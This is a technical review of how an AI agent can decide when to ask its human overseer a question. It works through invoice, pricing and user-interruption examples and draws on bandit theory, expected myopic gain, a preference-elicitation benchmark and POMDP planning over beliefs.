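Hay and colleagues' other result, about when stopping is right, does not carry over to repeated decisions. In the basic invoice example, with a query cost of 0.5, the one-step rule declines to ask at every belief the agent could hold. This proves that not asking is optimal for a single invoice, but the proof fails once a second invoice of the same kind is due. An agent therefore cannot check its one-step rule by confirming that it would give the same result at every later stage.

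### Asking too little can mean asking more often

An agent that asks too little early on may end up asking many more questions overall, because the questions that suit one decision can be a poor way to learn about a whole series of decisions.

Suppose ten kinds of invoice will each come up exactly once. For each kind, the probability that the overseer wants it paid is 0.7, and an answer about one kind gives no information about the others. The agent can ask a narrow question, which settles the present invoice and costs 0.2. It can also ask the overseer to explain the whole policy, which settles all ten kinds and costs 0.5.

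For the first invoice alone, the net value of the narrow question is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and that of the broad one is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The one-step rule therefore chooses the narrow question, and does the same for each of the other nine invoices, while a far-sighted agent asks the broad question at the start.

| Agent | Questions asked | Total query cost | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
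| Never asks | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| One-step rule | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Far-sighted | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Both of the agents that ask make every decision correctly, but the one-step agent's questions cost the overseer four times as much. This is consistent with the copying argument, because both agents ask at the first invoice. Only the one-step agent asks at the second, but by then their overseer models differ. If the far-sighted agent took over after five narrow questions, it would ask the broad question immediately, since five more narrow ones would cost 1.0. With only two kinds left, it would also ask narrow questions, because two of them cost only 0.4.

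Counting questions is therefore a poor way to tell whether a deployed agent is short-sighted. The count can also change abruptly. If the narrow question cost 0.35 instead of 0.2, an agent using the one-step rule would ask nothing and have an expected value of 7.0, while the far-sighted agent would still ask its one broad question and have an expected value of 9.5.

### How an agent stops learning for good

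The ten-invoice agent gets its answers inefficiently. An agent that stops asking while it is wrong has a worse problem, because it may then receive no evidence of its mistake.

An agent begins undecided between "pay" and "hold". Its overseer is right nine times in ten, with independent errors, and a question costs 0.3. The first answer is worth 0.4, so the agent asks under the one-step rule. If the overseer says "pay", the agent assigns 90 percent probability to "pay". A second answer of "hold" would only bring that back to 50 percent, where paying is still as good as holding, so a second answer is worth nothing for the present invoice and the agent does not ask for it. It pays this invoice and every later one of the same kind.

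The first answer is wrong one time in ten, in which case the agent repeats the error on every invoice. Its confidence stays at 90 percent because it learns nothing about the overseer's view by handling invoices without asking. Regret, the usual measure of such a loss, is the total shortfall against an agent that knew from the start what the overseer wanted. Here, the expected regret from wrong decisions grows by 0.1 with every invoice, without limit.

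A more patient agent could keep asking until one answer led the other by two. It would need about 2.4 questions on average and would settle on the wrong answer only 1.2 percent of the time. Over 100 invoices, it would spend about 0.4 more on questions than the one-step agent and gain about 8.8 from better decisions.

Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Michael Rothschild analyzed a shop that does not know how demand depends on price. He treated the shop's pricing problem as a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and sees only the reward of the option chosen. *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) explains that a learner that always takes the option with the best record so far can easily get stuck, because trying one option reveals nothing about the others. It may never retry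 a good option that did badly at first.

Rothschild also showed, more surprisingly, that a shop that plans optimally can get stuck. If it values future profit less than present profit, it will eventually settle on one price, which may not be the best. Rothschild called this incomplete learning. His shop chose from a finite set of prices. Andrew McLennan later found the same effect in a shop that can charge any price in a range, as *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) recounts. In *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, Easley and Kiefer (1988) showed that under general conditions a learner's beliefs settle, though not necessarily on the truth. They describe a class of problems in which it is optimal never to learn the truth.

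Permanent ignorance is thus not always a mistake. If an agent values each invoice 10 percent less than the one before, a gain of 0.3 on every invoice has a total present value of 3. When a perfect answer costs 4, the best plan is never to ask, even though the agent has a 30 percent chance of being wrong forever. The one-step rule asks too little only when the answer would have been worth its cost over all the decisions it could improve.

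### A pricing example

Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give an example simple enough to work through by hand. A seller makes offers to one customer after another, at any price p between 0.50 and 1.50, and production costs nothing. The seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct:

- Under curve A, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p, and the best price is 0.78.
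- Under curve B, a customer buys with probability 0.8 − 0.3p, and the best price is 1.33.

At a price of 1.00, both curves give a sale probability of 0.5, so whether a sale occurs is no evidence about which curve is correct.

Suppose the seller gives curve B a probability of 2/3. The average chance of a sale is then 1 − 0.5p, so the expected revenue is p(1 − 0.5p), which is highest at exactly 1.00. A seller who cares only about the next sale charges 1.00, learns nothing, and charges 1.00 again. That price loses about 8 percent of the ideal revenue if curve A is correct and about 6 percent if curve B is.

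A seller who starts with a different belief can be drawn towards this one. If the seller considers the two curves equally likely, the best immediate price is 0.92, and a customer buys at that price with probability 0.575 under curve A and 0.525 under curve B. Each customer who declines makes curve B slightly more likely and raises the next price. As the price approaches 1.00, each customer's decision reveals less about which curve is correct, and the probability of curve B approaches 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that this probability can never pass 2/3.

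Starting from 1/2, the probability of curve B must therefore end at either 0 or 2/3. Since its average must remain 1/2, it ends at 2/3 three times in four. The seller always gets stuck if curve B is correct, and gets stuck half the time if curve A is correct.

After 250 customers, the average loss across 10,000 simulated runs equaled the ideal profit from 14.5 customers. After 500, it equaled the ideal profit from 27.4. The loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers. A second policy avoided most of this loss by charging an experimental price of 0.50 whenever the probability of curve B was within 0.3 of the sticking point. Over 2,000 customers, it lost the equivalent of only 4.1 customers' profit.

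A seller who considers only the next sale does not always fall into this trap. With a different pair of demand curves, Harrison and colleagues found that the seller's price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, skipping the uninformative price of 0.95, so the seller learns quickly and the total loss stays bounded. *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Bidding in Truckload Markets* (2018) considers a rule that looks slightly further ahead by adding the value of the next observation to the expected revenue. For some demand curves, this rule can also settle on the uninformative price, because no single observation at another price would make up for the lost revenue.

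An agent with an overseer can stop learning more easily than the seller. The seller learns something at every price except one, but an agent that acts on its own prediction may learn nothing from any action, so it can stop learning over a whole range of beliefs. For example, if getting a perfect answer lowers the payoff by 0.2, the one-step rule stops asking when the probability of "pay" is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

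### Why some greedy learners succeed

Some research on greedy learners, which always take the action that looks best at the moment and never experiment, seems to contradict all this. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) prove in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that such a learner can do about as well as any other when its cases are varied enough.

One of their motivating cases is a doctor choosing treatments. Suppose there are two, and each one's expected result depends on the patient's measurements through an unknown linear formula. The doctor estimates both formulas from past patients, gives each new patient the treatment that looks better, and observes the result. The key condition, which Bastani and colleagues call covariate diversity, is that whatever the current estimates are, each treatment looks better for some share of patients, and those patients differ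 from one another in every measured respect. The doctor then keeps getting useful data on both formulas without ever experimenting. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of patients, the best rate any method can achieve.

The condition is quite restrictive. It fails if the formulas contain a constant term, as they would if one treatment had a fixed advantage for every patient. Without the condition, or with more than two treatments, the greedy doctor still succeeds with some probability, but may instead drop a good treatment early and never return to it, in which case regret grows in proportion to the number of patients. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose a method that starts out greedy and experiments only if the data on some treatment are not varied enough.

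*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) shows that much less natural variety can be enough. In its model, an adversary chooses the cases, and small random disturbances then alter them. If a single formula covers all the options, a greedy learner succeeds with no initial data. If each option has its own formula, the learner needs some initial observations of every option, but the number does not depend on how long it will run. Without enough of them, it has a fixed chance of failing permanently on some simple problems. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that, with enough diversity, the greedy learner almost matches the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem.

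Bastani and colleagues also cite a practical comparison on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy learner had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them.

All these learners see the result of every action they take. Variety helps because it leads them to take different actions, and the results correct their estimates. If the doctor never learned how any patient fared, the estimates would stay the same however varied the patients were. An agent that pays an invoice without asking usually gets no such feedback, since the payment goes through whether or not the overseer would have approved. These findings therefore apply to an overseer only if the agent gets feedback even when it doesn't ask.

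Overseers sometimes volunteer feedback, but it is often one-sided. Kannan and colleagues give the example of a lender that sees whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether rejected applicants would have. Similarly, an overseer may notice a payment the agent should not have made but overlook an invoice it wrongly held. The agent would then find out about its mistakes only if it was inclined to pay rather than hold.

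*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives an exact condition for greedy learning to succeed when there are finitely many possible reward structures. Roughly, what the learner observes after a wrong choice must be enough to show that the choice is wrong. The paper extends this result to other kinds of feedback. An agent that observes nothing when it acts on a wrong prediction does not meet this condition. The paper also finds that when the condition holds, almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds, so a greedy learner's success may mainly show that the problem was easy.

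The bandit problem closest to asking an overseer is one where every observation adds to the learner's loss. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) covers this problem in a study of settings where the best achievable worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3), with T the number of rounds. Kannan and colleagues prove a regret bound for their greedy learner that grows roughly as the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give 10,000 and 1,000, so even a learner that asks as well as possible can have substantially more regret when feedback adds to its loss.

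Variety in the stakes can still help an agent that receives no free feedback. In the basic invoice example, an agent following the one-step rule never asks. Suppose instead that one invoice in 50 is ten times as important as the others. An answer about that invoice is worth 3, more than the 0.5 deducted for asking, so the agent asks when it arrives, and the same answer settles all the small invoices that follow. On average, 49 small invoices come first and the agent loses 0.3 on each, so it ends up 14.7 worse off than if it had asked the same question at the start.

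## Counting every later decision that one answer improves

The simplest correction to the one-step rule credits an answer with what it adds to every later decision as well as the present one. The agent still assumes that it will ask nothing more afterwards. It then expects V(b) from each of the n decisions still to come, so the value of the future, F(b), is just n · V(b). If the decisions are all alike, the long-run value of the query, net of its cost, becomes

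(n + 1) · [V_post(b, q) − V(b)] − c.

For the basic invoice, this is 0.3N − 0.5, with N = n + 1. If the decisions differ, the agent works out the gain for each one and adds them up. Calculating F exactly would mean going through every question the agent might ask later and every possible reply, whereas the correction needs only the possible replies to one question and a forecast of the decisions ahead.

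### The value of a probe

Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (2007), applied this idea to BusyBody, a Microsoft Research program that estimates how much an interruption would bother a computer user. BusyBody logs typing, mouse movements, open windows, calendar entries and nearby conversation, and from these it estimates the probability that the user is busy. A second program uses the estimate to decide whether to deliver an incoming message at once or hold it for later. To learn, BusyBody has to show a pop-up now and then asking whether the user is busy, which is itself an interruption. The original version showed these pop-ups, or probes, at random times. Kapoor and Horvitz replaced the random timing with a formula:

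value of probing = k · (EVS_new − EVS) − C_probe.

EVS, the expected value of the system, is the average benefit per message of letting the system decide, compared with delivering every message immediately. EVS_new is the same average after the user has labeled the present moment as busy or not busy. k is the number of future messages the calculation covers, and C_probe is the query cost. The system shows the pop-up whenever the result is zero or more.

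EVS_new depends on an answer that the system does not yet have, so the system estimates it by trying out each possible answer:

1. It takes the moments the user has already labeled, together with a buffer of recent unlabeled ones, and calculates the average benefit per message under the current model. This gives EVS.
2. It adds the present moment to the training data with the label "busy", retrains the model and calculates the average again. It then does the same with the label "not busy".
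3. It weights the two new averages by the current model's probability of each answer. This gives EVS_new.
4. It multiplies the increase by k and subtracts the expected cost of the pop-up, which is higher if the user turns out to be busy.

In Kapoor and Horvitz's experiment, delivering a message carries a penalty of 8 if the user is busy and 1 if not, while holding it carries a penalty of 4 either way. Holding therefore lowers the penalty by 4 when the user is busy and raises it by 3 when the user is free. Suppose the buffer contains ten moments, four of them much like the present one, and the model assigns each of those four a 60 percent probability that the user is busy. The system holds messages at such moments, which lowers the expected penalty by (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 3) = 1.2 each time. It delivers messages at the other six, so they contribute nothing, and EVS is (4 × 1.2) / 10 = 0.48.

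Suppose also that the answer "busy" would raise the four probabilities to 80 percent. Holding would then save 2.6 at each of those moments, an average saving of 1.04 per message. The answer "not busy" would lower them to 30 percent, so the system would deliver the messages and save nothing by holding. EVS_new is therefore 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.624, a gain of 0.144 per message. The pop-up costs 8 if the user is busy and 1 if not, or 5.2 on average. It is therefore worth showing if at least 37 more messages are still to come.

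A one-step rule would never show the pop-up question, because in this experiment the pop-up bothers the user exactly as much as the message would. For a single message, it is always better to deliver without asking.

The larger k is, the smaller the improvement that justifies a probe. At an average cost of 5.2, the system needs a gain of 0.26 per message if k is 20, but only 0.013 if k is 400. Gains of that size are common when the model has few labels, because one more can change its predictions for many other moments. They become rarer as labels accumulate. A large k therefore makes the system ask often early on, as Kapoor and Horvitz point out, while a small k makes it ask rarely. They leave the choice of k to the user, who might want the best results over a period such as two weeks. If that period has a fixed end, k should also shrink as it passes, which moves the questions even further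 towards the start.

### A test on two people's logs

Kapoor and Horvitz tried the formula on two weeks of logged activity from a program manager and a software developer. Both had labeled some moments as busy or not busy in reply to random pop-ups, so the researchers could simulate when other strategies would have asked. They held back 20 percent of the cases for testing and set k to the length of the whole sequence. One rival strategy asked whenever the model's probability of "busy" was between 30 and 70 percent, and the other asked at random half the time. Net gain is the system's benefit on the test cases minus the cost of the probes.

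| Strategy | Manager: probes | Manager: accuracy | Manager: net gain | Developer: probes | Developer: accuracy | Developer: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of probing | 6 | 67.9% | 100 | 3 | 92.3% | 66 |
| Value of probing, no buffer | 12 | 63.0% | 42 | 3 | 84.6% | 59 |
| Ask when uncertain | 88 | 66.7% | −371 | 24 | 80.8% | −79 |
| Ask at random | 169 | 59.3% | −812 | 36 | 69.2% | −200 |

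Even with a horizon of several hundred cases, the formula called for only six questions to the manager. Heavy early asking can therefore still mean few questions, and after a few well-chosen labels, further answers may not help enough to justify an interruption.

Most of the difference in net gain comes from the probes themselves. The manager's accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 81 cases, so the lead of 67.9 percent over 66.7 percent is a difference of one case, while the uncertainty strategy interrupted the manager 82 more times. Choosing when to probe also mattered. When Kapoor and Horvitz trained models on the same small number of labels, drawn at random, accuracy fell to 59.3 percent for the manager and 50 percent for the developer.

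However, neither rival takes the query cost into account. The test shows that weighing questions against their cost is much better than ignoring it, but not how much of the benefit came from counting later messages. Measuring that would require a comparison with a rule that considers the query cost but only the present decision. With only two people, the numbers would be shaky in any case.

### Expected myopic gain

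Handling one message badly does not affect which message BusyBody gets next. But a robot vehicle's moves determine which choices it will face later, so multiplying one gain by k makes little sense. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), Cohn, Maxim and colleagues compare whole policies instead. A policy is a plan that gives an action for every situation the agent might be in.

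Let π be the best policy under the present belief b, and π_y the best policy after answer y. Let W(π, b) be the total reward the agent expects from following π from now on if its belief is b. Then

gain from answer y = W(π_y, b_y) − W(π, b_y),

expected myopic gain = Σ p(y | q, b) · (gain from answer y), summed over y.

The agent asks the question with the largest expected gain minus the cost of asking, provided that difference is positive. The rule is myopic only in assuming a single question, since the expected gain includes the answer's benefit to all of the agent's later decisions.

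Both terms of the gain use the updated belief b_y. Subtracting W(π, b), what the agent expected before it asked, would make an answer that brings bad news look harmful even if it saves the agent from a mistake. In the BusyBody example, the answer "not busy" lowers the average benefit from 0.48 to zero, although it is the only answer that changes what the system does. Under Cohn and colleagues' definition, the gain from "busy" is zero, because the system would have held the messages anyway. The gain from "not busy" is 0.36, because continuing to hold them would have lost that much per message on average. "Not busy" has a probability of 0.4, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.36, which is again 0.144.

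The two methods agree here because the probabilities after the two answers average out to the original 60 percent. A retrained model's probabilities may not average out this way. If the four probabilities rose to 90 percent after "busy" and fell only to 55 percent after "not busy", the system would hold messages in both cases, so the answer would be worthless. The expected myopic gain would correctly be zero, but Kapoor and Horvitz's subtraction would give the probe a value of 0.448 per message because the model had become more confident. Multiplied by a large k, this error could make a long series of useless questions appear worthwhile.

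Cohn and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal if the agent can ask exactly one question, must ask it now, and never changes its policy after hearing the answer. They then dropped each condition in turn, using two small simulated worlds. The first was a branching tree in which the agent made two choices, and the second was a grid of nine squares that it crossed to reach a goal. The agent could ask either how likely an action was to lead to each outcome or how rewarding a place was.

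In the first experiment, the agent unexpectedly received one or two random pieces of information after its question. It had valued a question about the effects of actions in the tree at 0.0212, but the question added only 0.0164 when one piece of information followed and 0.0121 when two did. An agent that had to give up 0.015 for the answer should have asked only if one piece was going to follow. The rule thus tends to overvalue questions when the agent will learn from experience anyway.

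In the second experiment, the agent chose two questions, one after the other. Its results ranged from 6 percent below to 8 percent above those of the best fixed pair of questions. It could beat the fixed pair because it used the first answer to choose its second question.

In the third experiment, the agent postponed its question as long as no possible answer would change its next move. Waiting raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869 for questions about the effects of actions in the grid, because by the time it asked, the agent knew which dangerous square it was near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards.

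How far ahead the agent looks also affects which question is best. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011), Cohn, Durfee and Singh placed an agent on a grid of 441 squares, with regions that gave rewards or penalties. The agent knew how its moves worked but not where those regions were, and it could ask what the human operator would do on any square. The researchers varied the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. At 0.2, expected myopic gain favored questions about squares near the start. At 0.999, it favored questions that helped find the best place to end up, since a penalty along the way hardly mattered over such a long future.

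They compared expected myopic gain with a rule that asked about whichever square left the operator's choice most uncertain. Expected myopic gain chose the better first question at every discount factor, as the theorem predicts. At a discount factor of 0.99, though, the uncertainty rule was ahead at the fourth and fifth questions. Neither rule plans a series of questions, but the uncertainty rule happened to produce a better one.

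### Learning from the decisions themselves

Some agents learn from the results of their actions without asking anything. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier (2012) apply the same correction to this case in *The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems*. Their rule, the online knowledge gradient, gives each option x a score:

score(x) = θ_x + n · ν_x.

θ_x is the current estimate of the option's value, and n is again the number of decisions still to come. The knowledge gradient ν_x is the amount by which one observation of x should raise the highest estimate:

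ν_x = E[highest estimate after observing x] − highest estimate now.

The agent takes the option with the highest score. For example, an agent writes weekly summaries in one of two formats, and the overseer grades each summary. The agent knows that format A earns 0.6. Format B either always earns 0.3 or always earns 0.7, with equal probability, so its estimate is 0.5. One trial of B would reveal which grade it earns. Half the time the highest estimate would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and otherwise it would stay at 0.6, so ν_B is 0.05. The agent would learn nothing from trying A again, so A's score is 0.6. B's score is 0.5 + 0.05n, where n is the number of summaries that will follow, so the agent should try B if n is greater than two.

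The 0.1 the agent expects to lose on the present summary replaces the query cost in the formula at the start of this section. The gain counts n times instead of n + 1, because an action's result arrives too late to improve the present decision. For an endless series with discount factor γ, Ryzhov and colleagues replace n with γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9.

### Estimating how often an answer will be useful

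A personal assistant faces a mixture of tasks, and any one answer is relevant to only some of them. The method that Wang and colleagues developed for web agents (October 2026) therefore estimates a separate total for each missing preference:

reuse value of preference m = E[Σ gain from knowing m, over all later tasks] − cost of asking.

The cost combines the user's effort with the risk of disclosing personal information. If the user refuses to answer, the cost still includes the effort. The sum excludes the current task, which Wang and colleagues leave to ordinary clarifying questions.

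To estimate the sum, the agent needs to know how often each kind of task will come up and how much the preference matters when it does. A language model, Qwen3-8B, forecasts the mix of tasks from the user's history. For the second part, the agent uses three sample tasks of each of 16 kinds, 48 in all, which a task generator produces without reference to any test user. The program that chooses flights, hotels and so on makes its choice on each sample task with and without knowing the preference. The agent averages the difference over the values the preference might have, and then calculates

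estimated gain = Σ (expected number of tasks) × (share of samples that involve m) × (average gain in those samples), summed over the kinds of task.

Suppose the agent expects three flight bookings and two conference trips. Seat preference matters in two of the three sample flights, with an average gain of 0.06, and in one of the three sample trips, with a gain of 0.03. The estimated gain from asking about it is (3 × 2/3 × 0.06) + (2 × 1/3 × 0.03) = 0.14, so the agent should ask the question if asking costs less than that. It starts with the question with the highest net value per unit of effort, recalculates after each answer, and stops when no remaining question is worth its cost or when it has used up its allowance for that interaction.

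### What the benchmark found

The benchmark provides the comparison missing from the BusyBody test. Its current-task rule uses the same costs, probabilities and task-solving program as the reuse-based method, but counts an answer's value only for the current task. Each simulated user has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start, and the benchmark calculates exactly how good each choice is for that user.

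The shares reported earlier, 5.1 percent acquired by the current-task rule and 80.3 percent by the reuse-based method, are of the 198 preferences that were worth asking about over 20 tasks only because of reuse. Such preferences made up 34.4 percent of the valuable and affordable ones over 20 tasks, but 21.2 percent over 10 tasks, because there was less reuse to justify asking.

The 5.1 percent is consistent with the proof that an agent following a current-task rule never asks about such preferences. The proof requires the gain to stay below the cost in every state the agent reaches, whereas Wang and colleagues classified preferences by their gains at the start, which other answers can later raise. In one case, knowing a user's favorite cuisine was at first worth at most 0.070 on any task, just under the cost of 0.075. Once the agent knew how far the user would travel to a restaurant, knowing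 the cuisine was worth 0.095 on one task, so the agent following the current-task rule asked about it. All ten of these acquisitions happened this way.

Across all 180 test users, the advantage was much smaller than these percentages suggest. The table gives averages over 10 tasks. The oracle is a benchmark policy with access to the hidden preferences and all upcoming tasks. It chooses the best questions and the best times to ask them. A question counts as unnecessary if its answer did not improve any task.

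| Method | Questions per user | Unnecessary questions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | – | 6.289 |
| Current-task rule | 2.0 | 31% | 6.664 |
| Reuse-based method | 3.7 | 39% | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 3% | 7.058 |

The current-task rule achieved 49 percent of the oracle's improvement over asking nothing, and the reuse-based method achieved 61 percent. The difference of 0.091 was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.06). Many preferences are worth asking about for a single task alone, and the current-task rule finds almost all of them.

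The advantage of the reuse-based method depends on the number of tasks. Over one, three or five tasks, it did no better than the current-task rule, and its point estimates were slightly worse. Over 20 tasks, it was ahead by 0.175. Wang and colleagues also generated 16,560 further users and selected the 60 with the most preferences that only reuse would justify asking about. For these users, the advantage was 0.354 over 10 tasks and 1.296 over 20. They are unrepresentative because of how they were selected, but the result confirms that the gain arises where the theory predicts.

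### Asking too much, and asking too soon

The reuse-based method asks nearly twice as many questions as the oracle. Over 20 tasks, the oracle acquired 44.9 percent of the preferences that depended on reuse, compared with the method's 80.3 percent, yet it gained more from them, at 0.369 per user against 0.307 before subtracting costs. A high acquisition rate therefore does not prove that the questions were good. Part of the gap is unavoidable because the oracle knows when a user's answer would not change any choice and can skip the question, whereas an ordinary agent has to ask to find out.

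The oracle also never learned any of these preferences before the first task that used them, while the reuse-based method learned 92 of the 198 early. Wang and colleagues caution that their oracle postpones a question whenever postponing loses nothing, so the result shows that asking early was unnecessary, not that it did harm. Asking early did help in a few cases involving other preferences, when two questions exceeded the limit for one interaction and the agent had to ask one of them a task ahead.

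This matters for the claim that one-step rules ask too little early in deployment. In the benchmark, the current-task rule went wrong by rejecting the question every time it became relevant. For these preferences, counting reuse helped because it led the agent to ask at all, not because it led the agent to ask earlier. An agent that waited until the first flight booking, then counted all the later ones when deciding whether to ask, would have lost nothing.

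It is less clear how much the result depends on the forecast. When Wang and colleagues replaced the language model's forecast with the assumption that all 16 kinds of task were equally likely, net utility was 6.760, practically the same as before. Another method ignored frequency and asked about the preferences with the largest effect on any kind of task. With the same spending limit as the reuse-based method, its net utility was 6.683. A rough idea of what matters seems to provide most of the benefit, at least when tasks are as evenly spread as they are here. But when Qwen3-8B ranked the unknown facts by how much they were worth knowing, using only its own judgement and under the same spending limit, net utility was 6.188, lower than for an agent that asked nothing.

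These results come from simulated users with fixed preferences and from one small language model. Real users may answer vaguely or find the questions more annoying than the cost model assumes.

### Guessing the horizon

Every version of the correction needs a number that the agent does not know, whether that number is k, a discount factor or a forecast of tasks. The damage from a wrong guess depends on whether it is too high or too low. In the basic invoice example, an agent that expects 20 invoices and gets one loses 0.2 by asking, while an agent that expects one, gets 20 and never asks loses 5.5. Guessing high is safer when the loss from asking is small compared with what the answers could save over a long run.

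Overestimating how many later decisions an answer will improve can also be a mistake when the question has a high cost. Suppose a full explanation of the policy on missing documents costs 5, and the agent expects 100 more invoices. The explanation seems to have a net value of 30 − 5 = 25. If the company changes its accounting software after ten invoices, and the new software rejects incomplete ones automatically, the net value is 3 − 5 = −2. Kapoor and Horvitz account for gradual changes by filling their buffer with the user's recent activity. But their formula still relies on the next k messages being similar to those in the buffer, and nobody can predict a switch to new software from past activity.

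If the agent is unsure how many later decisions will follow, it can use the expected number, because the formula multiplies the gain by the number of decisions. This gives the right value for asking now compared with never asking, but it can still lead the agent to ask at the wrong time because it leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that 20 more invoices of the same kind will follow the current one, and otherwise none will. The expected total is three, so under the corrected rule asking now is worth (3 × 0.3) − 0.5 = 0.4, and the agent asks. The agent could instead pay the first invoice without asking, and ask only if a second one arrives. That plan gains (20 × 0.3) − 0.5 = 5.5 with a probability of 10 percent, or 0.55 on average, which is better than asking now.

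### A thousand times zero

A longer horizon cannot help if one answer gains nothing on each decision, as in the earlier example of an overseer who is right only 65 percent of the time. Expected myopic gain and the online knowledge gradient have the same weakness because they also consider only one observation at a time.

The problem is less serious when the later decisions differ from one another. Suppose one invoice in ten is for a new supplier, and a wrong payment there is hard to recover. Paying correctly is worth 1, paying wrongly loses 1.5, and holding is worth 0, so the agent should pay only if the probability of "pay" is above 60 percent. The agent starts at 70 percent, so it pays. One "hold" answer from the overseer, who is right 65 percent of the time, lowers the probability to about 56 percent, and the agent switches to holding these invoices. Asking is therefore worth an average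 of 0.0475 per new-supplier invoice. Over 1,000 invoices, about 100 of which are for new suppliers, the total is 4.75, well above the query cost of 0.5.

BusyBody benefits from the same effect. Its buffer contains many different moments, and some are likely to be close to the point where the system switches from delivering to holding, so even a weak label can change a few decisions. An agent whose decisions are all alike has no such borderline cases, so it can recognize the value of a noisy overseer only by considering several answers together.

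## Planning whole sequences of questions

An agent that considers several answers together must decide what it will do after each possible reply, including whether to ask again. The exact method is to plan over the agent's beliefs about the overseer. The agent compares the value it expects after acting, when it has one fewer decision to make, with the value it expects after asking, when it has an updated model of the overseer.

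### Treating the belief as part of the state

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, worked out how to plan sequences of questions about a user's preferences. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem whose true state the agent cannot see. Here the hidden state is what the overseer wants, and the overseer model is the agent's belief about it. As *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) explains, this belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so the agent can plan as though the belief were the state.

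Let F_N(b) be the expected future value F(b) from earlier, now with N decisions left, including the present one. As before, suppose the agent learns nothing by acting. Then F_N(b) is the larger of two quantities:

value of acting now = V(b) + F_{N−1}(b),

value of asking the best question q = −c + Σ p(y | q, b) · F_N(b_y), summed over y.

The second line contains F_N again because a question doesn't use up any decisions. After the reply, the agent faces the same choice with a different belief and may ask again. The correction in the previous section replaces F_N(b_y) with N · V(b_y), which assumes the agent will ask no more questions.

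Boutilier's own version has only one decision, which ends the process. In one example, six possible outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the system does not know which pair the user likes. It can choose a gamble between any two neighbours, or a safe seventh option worth about 0.75.

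Suppose the system asks about one outcome and learns that the user likes it. Two pairs are still possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725, slightly less than the safe option. No single answer can change the choice, so a one-step rule asks nothing and takes the safe option. But a second question would identify the pair and make a gamble worth 0.95. If all answers were correct, a planner would need about 2.7 questions on average. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so the planner would end with about 0.90, compared with 0.75 for the safe option. The advantage is a little smaller under Boutilier's assumption that 3 percent of answers are wrong.

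### A plan of at most two questions

The same backward reasoning explains why, with the overseer who is right 65 percent of the time, asking again only after a "hold" pays off from 18 invoices on. The probability of "pay" is again 0.7 and the query cost 0.5. The agent may ask at most two questions, so it first works out what a second one would be worth:

1. If the first answer is "hold", the probability of "pay" falls to 0.557. An agent that stops there pays all 18 invoices and expects 10.02. An agent that asks again and follows the second answer is right 65 percent of the time, so it expects 11.70 − 0.50 = 11.20. The second question has a net value of 1.18.
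2. If the first answer is "pay", the probability of "pay" rises to 0.81. A second answer of "hold" would only bring it back to 0.7, so asking again is worthless and the agent stops.
3. The first answer is "hold" with probability 0.44. The first question therefore gives a 44 percent chance of gaining 1.18, which is worth 0.518, just above its cost.

Over 18 invoices, the plan gains 0.738 on average, against a query cost of 0.72. With 17 invoices it would lose 0.023.

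An agent needs to plan ahead only when deciding whether to ask the first question. After a "hold", an agent that counts all 18 invoices but considers one question at a time would ask the second question, because that answer alone is worth 18 × 0.093 = 1.68. But this agent never asks the first question, because it values that question at zero.

The two-question limit also makes the overseer look less useful than they are. A better plan is to keep asking until "pay" answers lead by one or "hold" answers lead by three.

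| Plan | Average number of questions | Gain per invoice | Fewest invoices that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 0 | None |
| Always ask twice | 2 | 0.041 | 25 |
| Ask again only after "hold" | 1.44 | 0.041 | 18 |
| Ask until one side has the required lead | 2.61 | 0.096 | 14 |

Planning a whole sequence of questions lets the agent consider enough answers together that they could affect its decision, and skip questions that earlier replies have made pointless.

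### Why exact planning soon becomes impossible

The invoice problem is easy because every question is the same. Ten answers can come in 1,024 different sequences, but the belief depends only on how many of them were "hold", so the agent has just 11 beliefs to consider. If the agent could choose from ten different yes-or-no questions at each step, each step would have 20 possible question-and-answer pairs, and a plan of ten questions would have about ten trillion paths. The agent would have to evaluate them all unless many led to the same belief.

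Planning is even harder when preferences vary by degree, because there are then infinitely many possible beliefs. Boutilier approximated the value function with a simple quadratic formula and fitted it by repeated calculation. On a desktop computer of the time, the main stage took about 3.3 hours for a problem with only four outcomes. Afterwards the system could choose a question in a few hundredths of a second, but it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because the approximation was too loose.

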